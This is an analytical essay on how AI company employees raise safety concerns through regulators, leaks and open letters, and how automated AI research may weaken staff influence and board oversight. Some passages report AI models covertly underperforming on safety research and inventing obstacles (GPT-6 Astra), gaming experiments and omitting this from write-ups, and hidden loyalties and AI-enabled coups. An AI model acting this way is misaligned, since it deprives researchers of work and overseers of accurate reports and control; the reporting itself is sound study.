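No one is publicly known to have used SB 53's new channels or the AI Office's tool, and the public does not know whether an employee's report helped prompt California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. It will leave out complaints made only through companies' internal channels.

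## Going to the press and the public

An employee who reports a danger to a regulator may wait months for an answer, and the public may never hear about it. A journalist can publish the same story within days. Staff can also testify to a legislature, make a statement in court, sign an article or give a recorded interview. The law treats revealing a company's secrets very differently from only giving an opinion.

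### Leaks and opinions

Most American whistleblower laws list who an employee can report to, and journalists are rarely on the list. Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and Boeing fired them. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them for talking to the newspaper. The law could have protected them if they had gone to the SEC or their own managers. California's SB 53 also leaves journalists off its list.

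The EU's whistleblower directive is more generous. It lets a person go public if they have reported a breach to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe the breach may put the public in imminent danger.

In the United States, an employee who leaks a secret risks dismissal and a lawsuit for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and the truth of what she revealed is generally no defence. Criticism is easier to defend, because a company that sues her for defamation has to prove that she made a false statement of fact.

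Employees of AI companies could lose their jobs for publicly expressing an opinion, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. In NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229 (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a television station that had dismissed technicians for handing out leaflets that attacked its programmes but didn't mention their contract dispute with the station. Engineers who call their employer's model unsafe without connecting this to their working conditions could be in the same position. However, California forbids employers to control their staff's political activities, which might protect an engineer who writes an article arguing for a new AI law.

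Witnesses have more protection than people who talk to reporters. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse anyone from answering a subpoena, and the federal trade secrets law of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in court documents filed under seal. Volunteering a secret at a public hearing is riskier. California's general whistleblower statute covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, but only if the witness reasonably believes that the testimony reveals a violation of law.

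People leak documents despite the risk because documents persuade readers more than opinions do. In September 2026 The New York Times described emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

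A few days later, David Robinson criticised OpenAI's safety culture under his own name in The Atlantic, but he had already resigned (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His article gives an expert's judgement, which other experts can dispute. The emails are much harder to dismiss because they show that executives received a specific warning before the accident.

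### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI (11) and Google DeepMind (two) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TechRepublic pointed out that the four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists, endorsed the letter.

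The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models but have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. They also considered whistleblower laws too narrow. They therefore asked the companies for four promises.

| What they asked companies to promise | What the companies have done |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested pay for such criticism | OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers in May 2024, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic said that July that it would not enforce such clauses against people who raised safety concerns |
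| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels, but neither is known to offer one that reaches all three |
| A culture of open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets | Some staff at both companies criticise them openly, but neither is known to have promised this in full |
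| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No frontier AI company is known to have promised this |

Anthropic has come closest to adopting the letter's four promises. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation in general terms, which falls well short of any of them. OpenAI had already announced the change to its exit papers before the letter came out, so the letter did not cause it. SB 53 has since made part of the second promise compulsory for large developers in California.

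The fourth promise is the hardest for a company to make, since each employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signatories tried to narrow it by agreeing that staff should not reveal secrets unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, people should use it first. A company that fears leaks would therefore have a good reason to build one. Embedded evaluators such as METR and Apollo could be the independent organisation that the signatories wanted, but an engineer who approached an assessor in person would not be anonymous.

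### Interviews on camera

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released filmed interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, out of 22 interviews it had recorded. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more, which he found absurdly high. He said he would leave the company if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger.

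When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams. The only person from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who had left it and founded Palisade. A December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts reached a much wider group, though only about a tenth of those contacted replied. The 1,489 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and an average of 18%. Nanda's view is therefore fairly typical of the respondents, while Irving is much more worried.

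The employers had little to deny, because Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development on 12 September and Sam Altman had agreed with him. Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Wiblin. Irving told Reuters that the calls for a slowdown did not go far enough, because companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

Neither Nanda nor Phuong is known to have suffered for taking part. That is encouraging, but they were giving personal estimates of a danger that company leaders also discuss in public. A current employee who criticised a particular product in an interview before its launch would test an employer's tolerance more.

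### What happens to people who speak out

The best figures on whistleblowers come from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined all 216 reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed each one. Employees exposed the most, 17%. Whistleblowers Blog reports that, among others, short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) exposed 14.5%, analysts 13.8%, and the SEC 6.6%. A 2007 draft of the paper put employees at 19% and the news media at 14%.

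In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that the company had dismissed them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their job because of the disclosure, according to Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), which summarised the draft. The companies may have disputed these allegations. Several people at each company must have known about a fraud of that size, and the figure still helps to explain why most of them said nothing.

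The 2007 draft found that financial rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected who came forward and did not increase frivolous lawsuits. Someone who exposes a dangerous but legal AI project can expect no such reward.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected cases from AI and other large technology companies. It started with more than 70 cases and published 22. Six of those concern named people, and 16 concern anonymous reports.

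| Named person | What they disclosed or opposed | What AIWI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | The non-disparagement agreement | OpenAI changed its exit papers |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Internal research on harm from its products | Testimony that shaped British and EU law |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | He resigned, and Google ended the project |
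| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety problems | A recall of 2 million vehicles; he won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexualised pictures from an image generator | Microsoft updated some safety features and kept selling it; he still works there |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | The blocking of a paper on AI risks | She lost her job, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics |

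All six tried internal channels first, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. Three later founded organisations that work to hold AI companies accountable.

AIWI sometimes credits these people with more influence than the evidence supports. Its introduction says that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53, but it later admits that the direct link is unknown. Haugen's testimony may well have strengthened the EU's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, almost a year before she went public. Only Kokotajlo's case is about a company whose main business is training frontier models.

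Journalists reported the 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said Grok had produced sexual abuse material involving children. AIWI relied on public sources for all 22 cases and did not ask the companies for their side.

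Choosing cases that people have heard of makes going public look more effective than it is. In a made-up example, 100 employees go public and 10 of them change something. A researcher searching old newspapers will probably find all 10 successes, but perhaps only 10 of the 90 failures. Half the cases she finds will be successes, though only one in ten employees succeeded. An engineer therefore can't estimate her own chances from AIWI's finding that every named case led to change.

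The fraud study has a similar problem because it includes only frauds that came to light. It leaves out employees who told a reporter about a fraud but couldn't persuade anyone. The 82% figure may overstate how often people who speak out are punished, since named whistleblowers are easier to punish than anonymous ones. But it also omits people whom a company silenced early and who never became known, which could make it too low.

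### What happens to companies

Disclosures hurt companies most when someone with legal power acts on them. One of AIWI's anonymous cases concerns a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved it. After it became public in August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

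The emails about OpenAI's tests could hurt the company in the same way. In October, eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. There is no sign that the emails prompted those lawsuits, but proof that managers ignored a warning can help a plaintiff's case.

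Anthropic's draft bill is a rare case in which outsiders can follow almost every step from disclosure to response. The company had been showing a few congressional offices its proposal for a federal AI safety law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Politico revealed the proposal on 16 October, citing three people with knowledge of the effort. Those people may not have been Anthropic staff, since people in the congressional offices had also seen the draft. The case is therefore good evidence of what publication can do, but not of what employees can do by leaking.

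Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also replace state rules on publishing safety plans, outside evaluation and reporting accidents.

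Critics read the text within hours. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they already were, according to remarks quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress. He was surprised that it didn't require the government to license the evaluators, whom the AI companies would choose and pay. But David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained that it would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

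Anthropic responded on Sunday 18 October, two days after Politico's story. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, promised to rewrite the passage on state laws so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, and that Anthropic was looking for ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei later agreed Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

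These were promises to revise the bill, and no revised text was public by 22 October. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts still described an early private draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Cimino also defended the bill's main idea, that a court should apply a demanding test before halting a model. Wiblin objected chiefly that states would lose any power to stop a dangerous project themselves, and Cimino did not offer to restore that power. Publication almost certainly caused the quick reply, since Cimino answered the critics point by point, but so far it has changed Anthropic's stated plans more than its position.

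### Do companies give way because they fear losing staff?

Wiblin thinks that public criticism of AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for little effort. He credits the companies' fear of losing staff and the many people inside them who want to do the right thing. He urged Anthropic's employees to object to the draft bill, and expected the policy team to "see reason" if they kept up the pressure. Mowshowitz rushed out his first post on the bill partly so that employees could ask questions.

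Some employees may have done so, but neither writer quotes one. Anthropic had a simpler reason to respond, since it needed votes in Congress and the safety advocates who would normally support such a bill were attacking it.

OpenAI's exit papers are better evidence for Wiblin's claim, because the company backed down within a week amid an uproar among its staff. The dismissals of October 2026 are evidence against it, since OpenAI has not reinstated the three researchers despite heavy criticism. Managers seem to give way when a large part of the staff objects and they lose little by conceding. This is a narrower claim than Wiblin's, and if it is right, an employee who goes public should probably choose facts that will trouble her colleagues as well as newspaper readers.

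### Secrecy, suspicion and misreading

Companies respond to leaks by looking for the person responsible. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with those records and work out which employees could have seen the leaked information. A search like this puts everyone who had access under suspicion, including people who have never spoken to a reporter.

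After a leak, companies usually show sensitive documents to fewer people. That protects secrets, but it also leaves fewer employees able to notice a failed test or a missing safeguard. Anthropic's promise to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff is valuable for this reason, and it would be harder to keep if newspapers began publishing those reports. Colleagues may also become warier of one another and stop writing down the doubts that a safety team most needs to hear.

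Readers can easily misjudge a leak. On 24 November Axios reported that at least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that the newest models were too powerful to release safely. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes one researcher as saying that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The two companies have about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, so 24 is roughly one in 670. These sources may know the models best, but outsiders can't tell because the sources are anonymous. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports that other researchers still believe people will always be able to control AI.

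The following day Axios described a widespread belief inside Anthropic that humanity should one day hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. One of its examples was a slide, several years old, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei replied that the story had confused letting AI govern people with letting it do particular jobs by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He opposed the first but thought the second was often desirable.

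Axios had the slide and also heard from several people that the belief was common at Anthropic. But readers can't tell from a few words of an old presentation whether the author was serious or whether anyone acted on the idea. An employee who signs an article can correct a misunderstanding the next day, but whoever leaked the slide can't explain it publicly without revealing their identity.

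## What happens to staff influence when AI does the research

A researcher's threat to stop work matters only while the company needs that work. Frontier AI companies are trying to hand more of it to AI systems that design and train their successors, a process called automated AI research or recursive self-improvement. If they succeed, a refusal or resignation will disrupt the company less. Each project will also need fewer people, so fewer will know enough about it to object, talk to a regulator or warn the public.

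The evidence for this argument is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies need their researchers | Observed: companies pay them enormous sums, and OpenAI's board gave way to its staff in 2023 |
| AI takes over researchers' work | Partly observed: AI writes most of the code, but people still choose what to research |
| Refusing or resigning costs the company less | Forecast: nobody has reported a company using AI to carry on through a strike or mass resignation |
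| Fewer people know what the company is building | Mostly forecast: companies already restrict secrets, but mainly because they fear leaks |

In the invented example of thirty researchers who leave in the same week, two thirds of the company's loss comes from the delay to its next model. AI agents that kept the model on schedule would prevent that part of the loss.

### How much of the research AI does

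AI has taken over coding fastest. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Engineers who no longer write code themselves can still be hard to replace if they decide what it should do.

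Google DeepMind's staff still play a central part in running its research, although AI writes most of its production code. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its research as a whole. AI wrote over 75% of its production code, but in September staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent, up from 7.5% in April, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The rest still needed a person's work, and people checked every change before release. They also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why training had gone wrong.

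The share that agents handle alone will reach 100% in a little over eight years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in about two years if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Two measurements are too few to show which forecast is better, and the last few per cent may be the hardest.

AI that designs experiments threatens researchers' jobs more than AI that writes code, because designing experiments takes judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight new AI research problems. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt at each problem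 became the standard for comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost, though the 95% interval for the efficiency estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that gave quick feedback and were easy to score. They did not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is what the most senior researchers do.

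Models did much worse when they had to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that people had recently invented, and that neither model had seen, for training a model on its own mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 made no improvement.

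Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. A company that relied on such write-ups could easily adopt a useless method, so it still needs people who can check the work. Two newer models came closer to the human invention but didn't match it, even though it was probably in their training data.

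METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best evidence that AI already speeds up a whole company. METR found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

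Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in interviews and informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees probably overestimated how much AI helped them, though human decisions and limited computing power could also have held the company back and explain some of the gap.

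Most researchers interviewed by the consultancy Gladstone AI, including some from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. But Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the company was "pretty far from the end state". Pichai and the researchers may partly mean different things, because AI can speed up every stage of research long before it can do research without people.

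### The few who are still needed

Automation could give some staff more leverage for a while. Suppose that developing a model takes 100 working days, of which 90 go on tasks that AI can learn and 10 on decisions that only a few people can make. AI then cuts the 90 days to 3. The whole project now takes 13 days, so it runs nearly eight times as fast. If those few people refuse to work for a week, they hold back as much progress as a stoppage of nearly eight weeks would have done before. (These numbers are invented.)

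Economists have a related idea called O-ring production, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When one bad part can ruin the whole product, improving the other parts makes it more valuable to get that part right. In the newsletter Import AI, its author applies this idea to automation and expects people to put more effort into the tasks that AI can't yet do. A researcher who can tell a real discovery from a lucky training run might then become more valuable.

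But the same automation creates competition for her job, because colleagues whose tasks AI has taken over may be able to learn it, and the company will have plenty of money to persuade them. It is also much easier to buy the loyalty of ten people than of a thousand. The ten are likely to be senior and own a lot of shares, and they may be close friends of the chief executive.

A company that depends on a few people also has a strong reason to automate their jobs next. Their leverage could therefore rise for several months and then almost disappear. If so, Scott Alexander's advice to organise soon makes sense, although nobody can say when the best moment will be. Epoch AI has begun a list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The list could help staff see whose work the company still needs.

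Staff could also use their present leverage to get promises that outlast it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests asking companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and how fast their AI is improving itself. Outsiders could keep using those figures after the employees who demanded them had left. An informal promise to listen to safety researchers would be worth much less, because the company could stop listening once it no longer needed them.

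### Seizing power without staff

People who want to take power illegally have always needed help. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the research group behind the analysis, lists leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials.

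One danger is that leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. An engineer asked to help rig an election might refuse, tell a colleague or call a journalist. An AI system trained to obey one person might comply, and the leader could run thousands of copies at once. This is the extreme case of staff losing influence through automation, because a leader who doesn't need their help can ignore their objections.

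A second danger is exclusive access. If a few people control a model far more capable than anyone else's, they can use it to plan and hack while their opponents have only weaker tools. Companies already keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. METR saw three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. This doesn't mean that anyone at Anthropic has used them to seek power, and a lead of a few months may be far too small for that. But if AI makes research much faster, a company a few months ahead could have a much larger advantage in capability.

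The third is hidden loyalty. Someone involved in training could make a model secretly favour them while it behaves normally in tests. If that model helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and after several generations a government might be using a model with that loyalty in its army. Nobody has shown that a frontier model has such a loyalty. Good tests or a suspicious colleague might expose one, but a company where AI does most of the training would have fewer such colleagues.

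A coup would still be difficult. A company's leaders would need to control enough computers, and probably physical force, while rival companies and several governments also had capable AI. The reason to worry now is that precautions take time and need people who can still refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties in models, and giving more than one group access to the most powerful systems.

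### The changes to Grok

An incident at xAI in February 2025 showed how few people it takes to change a widely used AI system. A company can alter a chatbot's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Users discovered that the prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it.

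On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the company's review process. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have people monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

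Both changes were so clumsy that users noticed them quickly. A hidden loyalty trained into a model would leave nothing in the prompt for users to find. Requiring a second person's approval is a sensible precaution against a rogue employee, but it does less to restrain a founder who can fire that second person.

### Asking the model to refuse

If staff can no longer stop an illegitimate seizure of power by refusing to help, perhaps the AI systems that replace them can. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, adopts this idea. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic."

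Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, which is one of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions. Claude may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

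The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec were less direct. They said that humanity should control how AI is used, and ruled out mass surveillance and uses that erode participation in civic life. But OpenAI presented these mainly as its own commitments, in an overview written mostly for human readers. It gave its models no equally explicit instruction to refuse OpenAI itself. The Model Spec also told models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI has since revised the document.

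In principle, Anthropic's approach is better if the danger comes from the company's own leaders, but those leaders also decide how the company trains its models. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution. The constitution also covers only mainline models, so a rogue executive might use a specialised model that it doesn't cover. The instruction is therefore most useful against someone who can give Claude orders but can't retrain it.

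### When a model refuses the wrong thing

In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of its GPT-6 Astra model that shows how this could go wrong. In August, researchers using Astra for safety research had noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. One project to measure sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the team switched to another model.

OpenAI's researchers tested this with pairs of coding tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Both tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the names, comments and documentation made one look like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

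Open refusals explained little of the difference, since a gap of 5 percentage points remained when the researchers left them out. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when they also excluded every attempt in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. In employees' everyday work, Astra's reasoning included an explicit decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests about capabilities. Both rates are low, but they exclude any case in which Astra didn't write the decision down.

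OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The gap had grown during training, and the simplest explanation was that Astra was too cautious, since safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as teaching another model to evade a monitor. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that a well-behaved model would just say that it didn't want to help.

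He is right that an open refusal would have been much better, because the researchers could have explained the task or used another model at once. Anthropic's constitution asks models to be open when they refuse. But a model that refuses openly can still be wrong. Suppose a board dismisses its chief executive and tells the company's AI agents to lock the executive's account, while the executive tells them that the directors are staging a coup. An agent that has seen only a few messages would struggle to tell who is right. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff, who knew far more than such an agent would, sided against directors who had acted within their legal powers.

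Another OpenAI experiment raises the opposite worry. It suggests that a company may be able to remove a model's objections by editing its weights, including objections that the public would want it to keep. That would suppress dissent more completely than dismissing an engineer who objects, because she can still talk to a reporter. In the experiment, researchers took the weight changes produced by one set of training data and subtracted them from the finished model, and Astra's gap disappeared. The method isn't part of OpenAI's normal training, and the result did not prove what had caused the problem.

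### Can directors oversee research they can't follow?

Unlike staff, directors and founders can keep their influence when the company no longer needs their work. Anthropic's founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote if AI did all the research, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could still replace directors. Automation might also help a board dismiss its chief executive, since staff could no longer halt the company's work by leaving. This assumes that the AI agents would take instructions from the new chief executive and that the old one no longer had access to them.

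Most directors have never been able to follow the details of AI research, and they don't have to. An airline's board can oversee safety without knowing how to repair an engine, because it employs people who do. But now those people may lose track too. If agents run thousands of experiments a week, the head of research will read summaries that other agents have written. Owen and Bye's study shows how misleading those summaries can be. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's newest models are also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

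Directors already have to rely on weak evidence about how fast AI is automating research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and poorly framed. Google DeepMind based its October assessment on a survey of 12 senior people. In late November its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Demis Hassabis in August, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The company may have sped up since October, or he may have been using a looser definition.

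Anthropic's threshold for extra security and monitoring is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached this point. METR's best estimate for October was a speed-up of about two times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August statement may have been correct at the time, since two of the three internal models METR examined finished training later. But a director who relied on it in October could have been badly out of date.

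Outsiders can't properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed much of it from the published report. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, acknowledged this. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Those are good reasons to keep the details from competitors, but not from directors or trustees.

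The board also has a commercial reason to let automation continue. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build its own successors. A director who wants to slow this down has to argue against what the company describes as its main plan, and she has less time to do it. If research runs twice as fast, the company can do what used to be six weeks of research in the three weeks that trustees might need to find a new director.

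A director who can't follow the research could still ask for some safeguards. The board could set a limit in advance, such as a test that every model must pass before it helps to train the next one. It could have people who didn't do the work repeat a random sample of experiments, and it could let embedded evaluators report directly to the directors. Above all, it could keep enough researchers who understand the work and are free to contradict the chief executive.
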